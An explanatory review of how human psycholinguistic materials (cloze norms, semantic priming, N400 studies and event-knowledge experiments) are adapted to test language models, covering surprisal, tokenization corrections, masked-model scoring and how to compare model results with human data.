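# Testing language models for semantic priming and event knowledge with materials from human experiments

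## What do cloze, priming and event-knowledge experiments measure in people?

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people understand and produce language, and a large part of it deals with anticipation. Someone who has read "She unlocked the door with her" half expects "key" and will take in that word more quickly than most others. Over about seventy years, researchers have assembled sets of sentences and word pairs that measure such expectations. They use these materials to work out how much comes from habits of wording and how much from knowledge of the world.

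A language model is a computer system trained to assign probabilities to words given the surrounding text. Because it can assign probabilities to possible next words, researchers run materials from human experiments through language models and compare the results with the human ones. The human results include written guesses, reaction times, eye movements and voltages measured on the scalp, and a model's results can resemble one of these without resembling the others.

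### The cloze task

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze task in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. An experimenter removes a word, asks a group of people to fill the gap, and counts the answers. The share of people who supply a given word is that word's cloze probability. In most sentence experiments the gap comes at the end, so people see only the words before it.

Researchers publish large collections of these counts, known as completion norms, so that others can pick sentences from them. For *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) collected answers online from 303 native speakers, with at least 100 answers to each sentence. They told people to type the first word that came to mind and not to try to be interesting. They then merged variants such as "bee hive" and "behive" by hand and corrected typos such as "deet" for "deer". For "He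 hated bees and feared encountering a", 43% of people wrote "hive", 19% "swarm" and 9% "bee", and the rest gave less common answers. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94% wrote "sour". The *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* provides similar norms for German, with about 138 answers per sentence. All 201 people who completed one of its sentences, about a streetlamp at night, wrote "light".

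The bee sentence and the baby sentence differ in constraint, which is how strongly a context points to one completion. The usual measure is the cloze probability of the most common answer, which is 0.43 for the bee sentence and 0.94 for the baby sentence. *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading* classed a context as highly constraining if this probability was at least 0.5. Peelle and colleagues also report entropy, which reflects the probabilities of all the answers. It is the sum of each answer's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. The entropy is 2.66 bits for the bee sentence and 0.48 bits for the baby sentence.

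Constraint is a property of the context as a whole, unlike cloze probability, which is a property of a particular word in that context. "Refrigerator" is an unlikely ending both for a sentence about a woman locking something at night and for one about a woman showing off something newly installed, but only the first sentence has a strongly expected ending, "door". Peelle and colleagues point out that people may process the same unlikely word differently in the two cases.

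Cloze works well when an experiment needs only coarse steps in predictability. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes a set of 216 sentence triplets by Brothers and Kuperberg in which only the lead-in to the target word changes. People often supply "glasses" after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", less often after "She looks very different when she has to wear", and almost never when they are told only that her mother was adamant. Across the triplets, the target's cloze probability averaged about 91%, 20% and 1% for the three types of lead-in.

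Cloze probability doesn't distinguish a sensible ending that nobody wrote from an absurd one. None of the people who finished the bee sentence wrote "colony" or "trombone", so both words have a cloze probability of zero, although "colony" is a sensible ending. Part of the reason is sample size. With 100 people, the smallest share above zero is 1%. If each person has a 1% chance of writing a word, there is still a 37% chance that none of them writes it (0.99^100). For a word with a 0.1% chance, that figure is about 90%. De Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023) note in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences* that words with a probability below one in a thousand will be almost entirely missing from any realistic sample, and that readers are unlikely to regard all of them as impossible.

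This matters if readers are sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, and they may well be. Nair and Oh found that reading times were fitted much better by the logarithm of cloze probability than by the raw probability. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is as large as the step from 100% to 10%. *Morphosyntactic but not lexical corpus-based probabilities can substitute for cloze probabilities* notes that experimenters have mostly neglected words in this low range because cloze provides no usable estimates for them.

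A standard repair, called smoothing, also avoids taking the logarithm of zero when calculating surprisal, the logarithmic measure used with language models. Nair and Oh's version adds 1 to a word's count and a constant, 200 in their preferred setting, to the number of answers. A word that none of 100 people wrote then gets a probability of 1/300, or about 0.3%, so "colony" and "trombone" still have the same probability.

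Cloze probability can be interpreted in two ways, and the response counts alone cannot show which is right, however large the sample. Each person gives one answer, which could be a random draw from their expectations or the word they think most likely. Suppose every reader privately gives "coffee" a 60% chance and "tea" a 40% chance of ending a sentence. If their answers are random draws, "coffee" will have a cloze probability of about 0.6. If they all write their top guess, "coffee" will have a cloze probability of 1.0 and "tea" will have zero. Nair and Oh trace the first view to earlier work by Smith and Levy. *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) takes the second view, treating cloze as a collection of people's top guesses that need not match any one person's graded expectations.

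Cloze answers are also slow. The review *Prediction in reading* notes that in ordinary reading the eyes typically rest on a word for 200 to 250 milliseconds, whereas people doing a cloze task have as long as they like to reflect and adopt a strategy. Cloze probability is therefore a good record of what people write when they have time to think, but an indirect record of what they anticipate mid-sentence.

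### Semantic priming

Semantic priming experiments measure how much faster people respond to a word when it follows a related word than when it follows an unrelated one. In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters and press one key if it is a word and another if it is not, as quickly as possible. Just before this string, called the target, they briefly see another word, called the prime. One participant might take 550 milliseconds to respond to "nurse" after "doctor", while another might take 580 milliseconds after "carpet". The priming effect is this difference, averaged over many participants and word pairs. On other trials the target is a non-word such as "nurch", so participants have to look at it before responding. In a common variant, participants read the target aloud, and the experimenter measures how long they take to start speaking.

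Priming depends heavily on the delay between the prime and the target. In a 1977 experiment, James Neely told participants to expect part of a building, such as "door", after the prime "body". When the target followed within 250 milliseconds, participants responded faster to "heart", an ordinary associate of "body", but not to "door". When two seconds separated the words, they responded faster to "door" and more slowly to "heart" than after a neutral prime. Psychologists interpret the quick effect as automatic, meaning that it happens whatever the person intends, and the slower one as strategic, since the person has had time to prepare a guess.

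Experimenters who want to know how memory is organized therefore keep the delay between prime and target to about a quarter of a second. They also include many unrelated pairs, so that guessing the target from the prime does not help.

Much of the human priming data comes from the Semantic Priming Project, which Keith Hutchison and colleagues published in 2013. They timed 768 people at four universities responding to 1,661 target words, each shown after related and unrelated primes. The tasks were lexical decision and reading aloud, with delays of 200 and 1,200 milliseconds. The data are available for each pair, so researchers can test whether the pairs that help people most also affect a language model most. However, the effect for any single pair is a small difference between two noisy averages, so nothing could predict it perfectly.

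### The N400

Electrodes on the scalp record some of the brain activity that precedes a key press. Mankowitz (2023), in *Category Mistakes Electrified*, recounts how Kutas and Hillyard discovered a brain response called the N400. Their participants read sentences one word at a time, and some sentences ended oddly, such as "He spread the warm bread with socks" instead of "butter". The odd endings produced a wave of negative voltage that began about 250 milliseconds after the word appeared and peaked at around 400. Later work showed that most words produce an N400, but its size varies. The difference between the responses to "socks" and "butter" is called the N400 effect.

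A large N400 is no evidence that the reader found a sentence impossible, because sentences that make sense can also produce one. A bill can be due at the end of the "hour", but the N400 is larger for "hour" than for "month". Mankowitz also describes an experiment in which Hagoort and colleagues had people read that Dutch trains are yellow (true), white (false) or sour (meaningless). "White" and "sour" both produced an N400 effect, with the same timing and nearly the same size.

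Researchers disagree about what the N400 reflects. Troyer (2026), in *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials dissociate general reading experience*, lists three proposals: retrieving a word's meaning from memory, fitting that meaning into the sentence, and the mismatch between the predicted meaning and the actual one. Under all three, the N400 relates to meaning and is smaller when the context has made a word's meaning easier to process.

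The response to a sentence's ending also depends on what the individual reader knows. In earlier work, Troyer and collaborators gave students sentences about Harry Potter's world, some with correct endings and some with wrong ones. For instance, a sentence might say that Harry's Patronus (a guardian spirit) takes the form of a stag, which is correct, or a lion, which is not. The students who knew the books and films best showed a clear difference between right and wrong endings, while those who knew them least showed no difference.

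The N400 and cloze probability are often correlated, but not always. In an experiment by Federmeier and Kutas, people read that the owners of a hotel wanted it to look more like a tropical resort, so they planted rows of "palms", "pines" or "tulips". Hardly anyone would answer "pines" or "tulips" in a cloze task, but the N400 was smaller for "pines" than for "tulips", apparently because pines have more in common with the palms that readers expected. Cloze misses this difference because it counts only each person's single best guess. The N400 also peaks before readers have time to reflect, which an untimed cloze task lets them do. *So Cloze yet so Far* concludes that there is no prior reason to think cloze is the best available measure of the predictions behind the N400.

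### Knowledge of events

People know that restaurants have waiters, menus and bills, and that the bill usually comes last. Psychologists use the term generalized event knowledge for what people know about how common events usually go, including who takes part, with what, where and in what order. In the 2000s Ken McRae, Todd Ferretti, Mary Hare and colleagues ran a series of priming experiments to test whether a single word is enough to activate this knowledge.

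*Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* (Vela-Candelas, Català and Demestre, 2022) gives the example of "arrest", which makes "police", "thief" and "handcuffs" easier to process when people read it. The effect also runs from noun to verb, as from "handcuffs" to "arrest". To choose pairs for the noun-to-verb direction, McRae's group asked people to list what nuns commonly do, or what people commonly use a crayon for, and took answers from near the top of the lists, such as "praying" for "nun" and "coloring" for "crayon". With a quarter of a second between the words, people began to say the verb 16 to 22 milliseconds sooner than after an unrelated noun. This held whether the noun stood for the doer of the action, the thing acted on, the tool or the place. Hare and colleagues found that nouns naming whole events have a similar effect, so that "trip" speeds up responses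 to "luggage" and "accident" speeds up responses to "policeman".

Sentences allow a harder test, because they can make an expectation depend on two words at once. In *Event-Based Plausibility Immediately Influences On-Line Language Comprehension* (2011), Matsuki and colleagues had people read sentences in which Donna used either the shampoo or the hose to wash either her filthy hair or her filthy car. All four combinations are possible, and "wash" accepts both objects. Still, people read "hair" faster after "shampoo" than after "hose", and eye-tracking showed the difference from the first time their eyes landed on the word. *Effects of Event Knowledge in Processing Verbal Arguments* (2010) reports a similar experiment in which the doer and the verb together set up the expectation. For example, a mechanic is likely to check brakes, while a journalist is likely to check spelling. Metusalem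 and colleagues later extended the approach to short scenarios.

How quickly this knowledge affects reading is less certain. Vela-Candelas and colleagues describe an experiment by Warren and McConnell in which a man uses a blow-dryer to dry thin spaghetti (odd but possible) or a photo to blackmail the spaghetti (impossible). The impossible version slowed readers immediately, while the odd one had a somewhat delayed effect. The timing of the effect in Vela-Candelas and colleagues' own experiment falls in between. When a terrorist interviewed someone, or a journalist kidnapped someone, Spanish readers' first pass over the verb took no longer than usual. But they spent more time going back over earlier words before moving on, and their total time on the verb rose from 671 to 778 milliseconds. So atypical events slow readers while they are still reading the sentence, but perhaps not as promptly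 as events the verb rules out.

### Event knowledge or word association?

Much of this could be explained by how often words occur together, without any knowledge of events. "Nun" may speed up responses to "praying" because people have often met the two words close together, rather than because they know about convents. Even the shampoo sentences have this weakness, since "shampoo" and "hair" often appear together whether or not anybody mentions washing.

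Researchers try to rule out word association as a simpler explanation mainly through norming, which means testing the materials on a separate group of people beforehand. McRae's group asked people about specific roles in events, rather than for any word that came to mind. They formed the unrelated pairs by reshuffling the related ones ("sniper" before "praying"), so the same words appeared in both conditions. Matsuki and colleagues created their combinations of tool, verb and object in a norming study aimed at event knowledge, and a second experiment showed that a direct link between tool and object could not produce the result. This rules out an association between two words, but a reader could still have learned from text that "hair" tends to follow "shampoo" and "wash" together, which is also a pattern of wording.

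McRae's group accepted that their pairs are associated in the broad sense, but claimed that people learn the relation behind the association (nuns are the ones who pray). Experiments that vary the grammar give this claim some support. Ferretti and colleagues played people the fragment "She arrested the" and found that it sped up responses to "crook" but not "cop". "She was arrested by the" sped up responses to "cop" but not "crook". A bare link between "arrest" and "cop" should speed up responses to "cop" equally after both fragments. Ferretti also found that "was skating" primes "arena" and "had skated" does not, which fits the idea that people picture a location while an event is still going on.

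The skating result is weaker evidence than it looks. *Rational Adaptation in Using Conceptual Versus Lexical Information in Adults With Aphasia* (Dresang, Warren and colleagues, 2021) summarizes work in which Willits and colleagues found that, in large bodies of text, forms like "was skating" occur near words for places more often than forms like "had skated". The pattern varies from verb to verb, and Willits and colleagues used that variation to separate the effects of event knowledge from those of co-occurrence. Event knowledge drove the results when people judged how likely an action was to happen in a place, or whether a word named a place at all, but co-occurrence drove them when people read the target word aloud or completed a sentence. McRae's group tested "nun" and "praying" by having people read aloud, and the cloze task is sentence completion, so neither task measures only what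 people know about events.

Dresang and colleagues then tested the two explanations in one experiment. They paired each of 48 verbs with a noun from the same event that seldom appears near it in text ("pencil" before "write"), a noun that often appears near it without being a typical participant ("name" before "write"), and an unrelated noun ("water"). The 15 healthy adults, with an average age of 63, showed more priming from the nouns that often appear near the verb than from the event nouns. The 17 participants whose strokes had left them with aphasia, a language impairment, showed more priming from the event nouns than the healthy group did. The groups were small, and the two types of related noun were not perfectly separated, since people do write names. The prime also appeared half a second before the verb, twice the delay in the first "nun" and "praying" experiment, so participants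 may have had some time for the deliberate guessing that Neely found at long delays.

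## How is a human experiment turned into a test of a language model?

Researchers usually start with the sentences that experimenters publish with their results. *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2022) uses sentences from three N400 experiments. One item reads "Meg will go to the park to walk her dog tomorrow", with "tail" and "tyre" as nonsensical replacements for "dog". Michaelov and Bergen cut every sentence just before the critical word, the one for which the original experimenters had measured the brain response. The models therefore received only "Meg will go to the park to walk her", which is all that the human readers had seen before reaching that word.

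A language model uses such a fragment to calculate a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. The researcher can look up the probabilities for "dog", "tail" and "tyre" without asking the model a question or having it write anything.

The next step is to convert each probability to surprisal:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | context)

Here P(word | context) is the probability of the word given the text before it. The base-2 logarithm gives surprisal in bits, and each additional bit means the probability is halved. Suppose a model assigns "butter" a probability of 1/2 and "socks" a probability of 1/65,536 after "He spread the warm bread with" (both figures are invented). Since 65,536 is 2 to the power of 16, "butter" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "socks" has a surprisal of 16 bits.

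Finally, the researcher repeats this for all the items and compares the conditions, as the original experimenters did. If odd endings produced a larger N400 than expected ones, the researcher checks whether they also have higher surprisal.

Word-pair experiments need more adaptation, because they have no sentence to cut. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, put the prime before a sentence with a gap. For the target "pilot", they gave the model "airplane" and then "I want to become a", followed by the gap. In the comparison condition, they replaced "airplane" with "table". They subtracted the target's surprisal after the related prime from its surprisal after the unrelated one, by analogy with the difference in human reaction times. The tasks are still quite different, because a person in a priming experiment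 responds to a word on the screen, while the model predicts a word it hasn't been given.

### From surprisal to effort

Researchers who compare surprisal with reading times or brain responses assume that the model's probabilities resemble the reader's expectations, which nobody can observe directly. They also assume that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. This second assumption comes from surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s.

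*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) contrasts surprisal theory with a rival account of why predictable words are easy to read. In surprisal theory, readers hold many possible interpretations of a sentence at once, and the effort comes from revising them when a new word arrives. The size of that revision equals the word's surprisal. In the rival account, readers do some of the work on likely words in advance, so effort should fall in proportion to the word's probability.

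The two accounts differ most for unlikely words. Suppose the model in the bread example gives "bakers" a probability of 1/4,096, or 12 bits. "Bakers" is as absurd an ending as "socks", but it is related to bread. The two probabilities differ by only about 0.0002, so if effort follows raw probability, people should find the words equally hard. In surprisal they differ by 4 bits, more than a quarter of the distance between "butter" and "socks". Many of the materials in this field compare one anomalous word with another, so whether the difference between them is large enough to need explaining can depend on the scale used.

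Shain and colleagues tested the accounts on six English datasets with over 2.2 million reading-time measurements, using probabilities from five language models. They fitted statistical models that could learn a curve of almost any shape, and compared these with versions restricted to a particular shape. A straight line in surprisal predicted data held back from the fitting better than a straight line in probability or the curved alternatives did. Reading times kept rising as word probability fell below about 2%, where a straight line in probability predicts almost no further change.

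This is good evidence for using surprisal with reading times, but the results depended on the model. The smallest version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. With GPT-3's probabilities, reading times rose faster than surprisal did. Shain and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included the texts, which would make its surprisal values too low, especially for the most surprising words. They also mention an earlier study of brain responses in which raw probability and surprisal each had an effect, so the result for reading may not carry over to the N400.

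*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linking hypothesis" for any rule that maps a model's output to a human measure. Researchers can use surprisal, measure distances between the model's internal representations, or ask the model for a rating. A strong match under one linking hypothesis may weaken or disappear under another, so a claim that a model "matches people" is incomplete without the rule that produced the match.

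### Left-to-right and masked models

GPT-2 and related models predict what comes next from the preceding text alone, which suits a sentence cut off just before the critical word. BERT and RoBERTa are masked models, trained to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides.

To test a masked model, the researcher puts a blank marker in place of the critical word and reads the model's probabilities for that position. Any words after the blank could give the model information that human readers lacked. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) avoided this by using contexts in which the missing word comes last, but still placed a full stop and an end marker after the blank so that BERT would be more likely to predict a single word than the beginning of a phrase. Michaelov and Bergen gave their masked models only the text before the critical word, so two tests of BERT on the same sentences can give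 it different inputs.

A single blank can hold only one entry from the model's vocabulary, which rules out many rarer words. Ettinger dropped items whose expected answer was missing from BERT's vocabulary, reducing one set from 40 items to 34 and another from 120 to 88. Dropping these items makes the scores easy to interpret, but the words in the remaining items are probably more common than those in the original set. In the set of 34, each item also changes the score by about three percentage points.

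### Words split into tokens

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "souvenir", so the word becomes "so", "uven" and "ir". For a left-to-right model, the probability of a split word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding surprisals, so researchers add the tokens' surprisals to get the surprisal of the word.

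If "so" has a probability of 1/64, "uven" after it 1/16, and "ir" after both nearly 1 (these figures are also invented), the word's surprisal is 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 bits. Averaging over the tokens, which might seem fairer to long words, gives misleading results. "Souvenir" averages only 3.3 bits per token, so it would appear more likely than a one-token word such as "gift" at 5 bits, even though "gift" is 32 times as likely. *BEAR* (2024), a test of factual knowledge in both kinds of model, uses the same two words to explain why averaging gave worse results than summing.

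Even the sum can be wrong because of how models handle spaces. In GPT-2 and many later models, a token that begins a word includes the space before it, and nothing marks where the word ends. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, illustrate the problem with "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". The probability of "matron" is therefore the probability of "mat" multiplied by the probability that "ron" follows, which is at most 1. So "matron" can never be more likely than "mat", even though it makes more sense in this sentence.

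Suppose the token "mat" has a probability of 0.01 here, and "ron" follows it 99% of the time. The usual calculation gives the word "mat" a probability of 0.01 and "matron" 0.0099. Their sum is nearly twice the 0.01 available for both, and across a whole vocabulary the total can exceed 1. The calculation also counts some of the improbability of the word "mat" against the next word. If that word is "in", its probability after "mat" is at most 0.01, because "ron" has the other 0.99.

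Oh and Schuler's correction multiplies the word's probability by the chance that a new word starts after it, and divides by the chance that a new word starts where it does. With the figures above, the probability of "mat" falls to about 0.0001, and its surprisal rises from 6.6 to 13.3 bits. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived a similar correction and found that many recent studies had used the faulty calculation. They repeated two earlier analyses with the corrected values, which changed the measurements but not the conclusions.

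The problem should matter most when a critical word is also the beginning of a longer word, or when the model gives a high probability to a comma after it. Researchers still disagree about the remedy. Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, object that a space belongs no more to the word before it than to the word after it. They propose converting the model's output to probabilities for characters and calculating surprisal for any stretch of text the experimenter chooses. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, point out that the 2024 corrections treat a word at the start of a text and the same word later on as different units. They also say no fixed rule for punctuation can work, because a comma falls inside "1,000" but ends a clause elsewhere.

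### Scoring whole sentences

Some materials have no single critical word. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words in a different order, so researchers need a score for the whole sentence. For a left-to-right model, they add the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

The total is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence. It is negative, and a total closer to zero means the sentence is more likely.

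Masked models don't provide this figure directly. Instead, researchers blank out one token at a time, record the log-probability of that token given all the others, and add up the results:

log P(w₁ | all other tokens) + log P(w₂ | all other tokens) + …

This sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood because it is not the logarithm of any sentence's probability. For example, each word in "Hong Kong" is almost certain when the other is visible, so the pair hardly lowers the score, even in a sentence where a mention of Hong Kong is unexpected.

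Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that the same thing happens inside words. BERT can easily fill in "so" when "uven" and "ir" are visible, so "souvenir" gets a high score even when it is a surprising word in its sentence. Their correction blanks out the target token and any later tokens of the same word. BERT then has to predict "so" without the rest of the word, "uven" from "so", and "ir" from both. They also tried blanking out the whole word each time, but this penalized split words too heavily.

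Under the original method, longer sentences tended to get better scores, although they should get worse ones. The correction removed this pattern and brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that mostly test grammar, accuracy rose only slightly, from 84.2% to 84.7% for BERT and from 85.4% to 86.7% for RoBERTa. The choice of method matters more for materials with many rare words. In Kauf and Ivanova's own sentences about events, about a fifth of the words were not single tokens in BERT's vocabulary.

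The corrected score still reveals how many tokens the missing word has, because each token gets its own blank. Synonyms also affect both kinds of sentence score, because probability is split between words such as "laptop" and "computer". Kauf and Ivanova therefore recommend using the scores mainly for minimal pairs or multiple-choice items, where these influences are easier to control.

### Four ways to measure the outcome

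Top-k accuracy is the share of items for which the most common human answer is among the model's k most likely words. Ettinger used k = 1 and k = 5. The measure gives no credit for a sensible answer that few people wrote, and it penalises the model when people disagree. In some of Ettinger's items, no more than 17% of people gave the most common answer. Top-k accuracy also ignores the rest of the distribution. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared more of the distribution and found that models gave human answers too little probability, ranking common answers too low and rare ones too high.

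Accuracy on minimal pairs is the share of pairs in which the better version gets the higher probability or sentence score. Guessing would give 50%. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so 0.0002 against 0.0001 counts as much as 0.9 against 0.0001. To exclude trivial differences, Ettinger also counted only the cases where the better version's probability was higher by more than 0.01. But a threshold on the difference in raw probability also excludes some large ratios. A word with a probability of 0.008 in the right context and 0.0001 in the wrong one would not count, despite being 80 times as likely in the right context.

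Correlating a model's scores with human scores uses the whole range of items and captures differences of degree. But a model's score for a sentence also depends on much other than the property being tested, including the sentence's length and how common its words are, which people rating plausibility are supposed to ignore.

Mixed-effects regression estimates the effect of one factor while accounting for others. The "mixed" part lets each sentence, word or participant have its own baseline. Michaelov and Bergen used it to test whether related and unrelated anomalous words differed in surprisal. Such a difference can be statistically reliable on average even if many individual items show the opposite difference.

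Researchers also use regression to predict human data from surprisal. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) describes a common version, in which the researcher first predicts reading times from word length, word frequency and position in the sentence, then adds surprisal and measures how much the fit improves. The improvement depends on the other predictors in the regression. After correcting for spaces, Oh and Schuler found that surprisal fitted reading times worse, while Pimentel and Meister found that it fitted them slightly better, even though both pairs used the same family of models and two of the same collections of reading times. Oh and Schuler suspect that the different baseline predictors explain the conflict. Surprisal can also improve the fit while predicting effects that are much too small. For example, when a sentence at first leads readers to the wrong grammatical structure, they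 slow down far more than surprisal predicts.

### When the measures disagree

One of Ettinger's sets pairs fragments such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", which "served" continues well, with versions that swap "customer" and "waitress", making "served" a poor continuation. The larger version of BERT ranked the most common human answer first for only 13.6% of the items, and among its top five for 37.5%. Yet it gave the good verb a higher probability in the original fragment than in the swapped one for 86.4% of the items. With the 0.01 threshold, that figure fell to 43.2%.

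These results are compatible because the two measures make different comparisons. Top-k accuracy compares "served" with every other word in one context, while the pair measure compares "served" with itself in two contexts. If BERT gave "served" a probability of 0.005 in the right version and 0.004 in the swapped one, it would pass the pair test but fail the threshold, and it could easily fail the top-five test too. Either figure alone would mislead readers about BERT's knowledge of who serves whom, since 86.4% suggests that it knows a lot and 13.6% that it knows very little.

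High pair accuracy also doesn't guarantee a high correlation with human ratings. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models on pairs like the teacher and the laptop. The models gave the sensible version a higher score in 93% to 98% of pairs, but the correlation between their scores and human plausibility ratings averaged only 0.59. When both participants were living beings, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reverse, the models were right in 74% to 84% of pairs, and the average correlation was 0.17.

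Word frequency can produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives a sensible sentence a log-probability of −30 and its reversed version −36. A second pair, with rarer words, gets −40 and −44. The sensible sentence scores higher in both pairs, but the nonsensical sentence from the first pair also scores higher than the sensible one from the second. Both sentences in a pair use the same words, so the effect of word frequency largely cancels out within a pair but not across pairs. Kauf and colleagues therefore also ran a regression that included word frequency and sentence length, to estimate how much plausibility contributed to the scores.

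## Do language models show semantic priming?

Before testing whole language models for priming, researchers compared human priming times with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, computed from the words that occur near a given word in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the words are largely unrelated.

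Mandera and colleagues (2017) used these cosines to predict how quickly people responded to 5,734 word pairs from the Semantic Priming Project. Word frequency, word length and the number of similarly spelled words explained 38.9% of the variation in lexical decision times. Adding the best vectors, which came from subtitles, raised this to 45.7%. For reading aloud, adding vectors raised it only from 31.2% to 33.2%. The vectors predicted lexical decision times as well as people's answers when asked which word a cue brings to mind. On the 2,904 pairs with such answers, the vectors explained 42.3% of the variation and the answers explained 41.7%.

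Ettinger and Linzen (2016), in *Evaluating vector space models using human semantic priming results*, found the clearest gain in lexical decision with a 200-millisecond delay, which leaves people little time for deliberate guessing. The gain disappeared when they added random noise to the vectors.

The cosine between two word vectors doesn't show whether the words are close because they are similar in meaning or because they are associated. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, cite a meta-analysis in which similarity of meaning produced about half as much priming as association did. They object to using one number to predict both similarity and association, because psychologists distinguish the two.

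Vector similarity also seems to predict responses better in single-word tasks than in reading. In *A Novel Approach to Map the Causal Impact of Brain Stimulation* (2026), similarity scores from a language model predicted response times on individual trials in every semantic task except priming with social concepts. But *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) reports little sign that a word's similarity to its context predicts the N400 or reading times. Only two of 20 regressions gave even weak evidence of an effect, and in one of them people read more slowly when the word was more closely associated with its context.

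### Facilitation in BERT

Vector similarity can't show whether a prime changes what a model predicts in a sentence. The test that Misra and colleagues ran on BERT, with "airplane" or "table" in front of a sentence with a gap, can. They called the resulting difference in surprisal facilitation:

facilitation = surprisal of the target after the unrelated prime − surprisal of the target after the related prime

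Facilitation measures how many times as likely the target is after the related prime as after the unrelated one, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. In an invented example, BERT gives "pilot" a probability of 1/256 after "table. I want to become a" and 1/32 after "airplane. I want to become a". The surprisals are 8 and 5 bits, so facilitation is 3 bits, and "pilot" is 2³ = 8 times as likely after "airplane" as after "table". Facilitation would be negative if "pilot" were more likely after "table".

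Misra and colleagues began with 3,322 triples from the Semantic Priming Project, each consisting of a target, a related prime and an unrelated prime. They also wanted to know whether priming depends on how strongly the rest of the sentence constrains the missing word. For the target "key", the prime "lock" could add a lot to "He lost the ___ yesterday" but very little to "She opened the door using a ___". So for each target they looked for ten sentences from simple short stories, one for each tenth of a constraint scale from 0 to 1. They added an eleventh, neutral context, "the last word of this sentence is", which fits almost any word. They dropped targets that were missing from BERT's vocabulary or lacked suitable sentences, which left 2,112 triples.

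Misra and colleagues calculated the constraint scores from BERT, not from human cloze answers. They took the probability of the most likely filler without a prime and averaged it over BERT-base and BERT-large.

Both sizes of BERT showed priming. Facilitation and the share of items with positive facilitation were both largest in the neutral context and shrank as constraint rose. "The next word is airplane" produced more facilitation than the bare word "airplane" at every level of constraint, except that the two forms were about equally effective for BERT-large in the neutral context.

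Facilitation declines with constraint partly because surprisal cannot fall below zero, so facilitation can never exceed the target's surprisal after the unrelated prime. If BERT already gives "key" a probability of 80% in the door sentence, its surprisal is 0.32 bits, and no related prime can reduce it by more than that. This limit doesn't explain the items in which the related prime made the target less likely.

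Misra and colleagues found that, when the context is uninformative, word pairs from a human priming database tend to affect BERT in the same direction as they affect people. They did not test whether the pairs that produce the most facilitation in people also do so in BERT.

### Which relations produce the most priming?

In the neutral context, synonyms ("fury" before "anger"), members of the same category ("sofa" before "bed") and antonyms ("shallow" before "deep") produced considerably more facilitation than the other relations. The pairs closest to event knowledge, such as "court" before "judge" and "arrow" before "bow", produced less, though only 35 triples involved an instrument, compared with 418 that involved synonyms. Misra and colleagues suggest that synonyms, antonyms and category members may occur together more often in BERT's training text, or that BERT may have learned something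 more general about these relations.

In *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023) used vectors from an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family to compute the cosine between the words in each of 6,646 pairs. The cosine was 0.35 for "lime" and "lemon" and −0.03 for "tourist" and "lemon". Synonyms, antonyms and category members averaged above the 60th percentile of similarity, while words that go together in phrases, such as "mountain" and "top", averaged about the 30th. People's response times differed much less between relations. They concluded that GPT-3 organizes words more by meaning and less by co-occurrence than people do.

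This conclusion is open to doubt. OpenAI designed that model to capture similarity, so its vectors may be weak evidence about GPT-3's own word predictions. Pairs from the same kind of event also scored as high as antonyms, at the 68th percentile, which doesn't match the pattern in BERT.

The human scores are a bigger problem. Digutsch and Kosinski used people's response times to the target after each prime, without subtracting the time after an unrelated prime. A word that people always recognize slowly therefore looks as if nothing primes it. Their list of the largest disagreements includes "England" and "Britain", because the model rated the words as very close but people responded unusually slowly. Yet in response times from the same project, listed in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2024), people responded to "Britain" 1.46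 standard deviations faster after "England" than after "like", the largest priming effect among the 50 pairs in that paper. The same problem affects the comparison between relations, because different relations involve different targets.

Abramski and colleagues tested for priming in models' word associations. They gave Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku about 12,000 cue words, 100 times each, and asked for three associated words each time. They then linked cues to responses in a network, with stronger links for more frequent responses. To simulate priming, they placed "activation" on the prime, let it spread from word to word along the links, and measured how much reached the target. More activation reached the target from related primes than from unrelated ones. The amount correlated with human response times at −0.61 to −0.66, compared with −0.63 for a network built from human associations.

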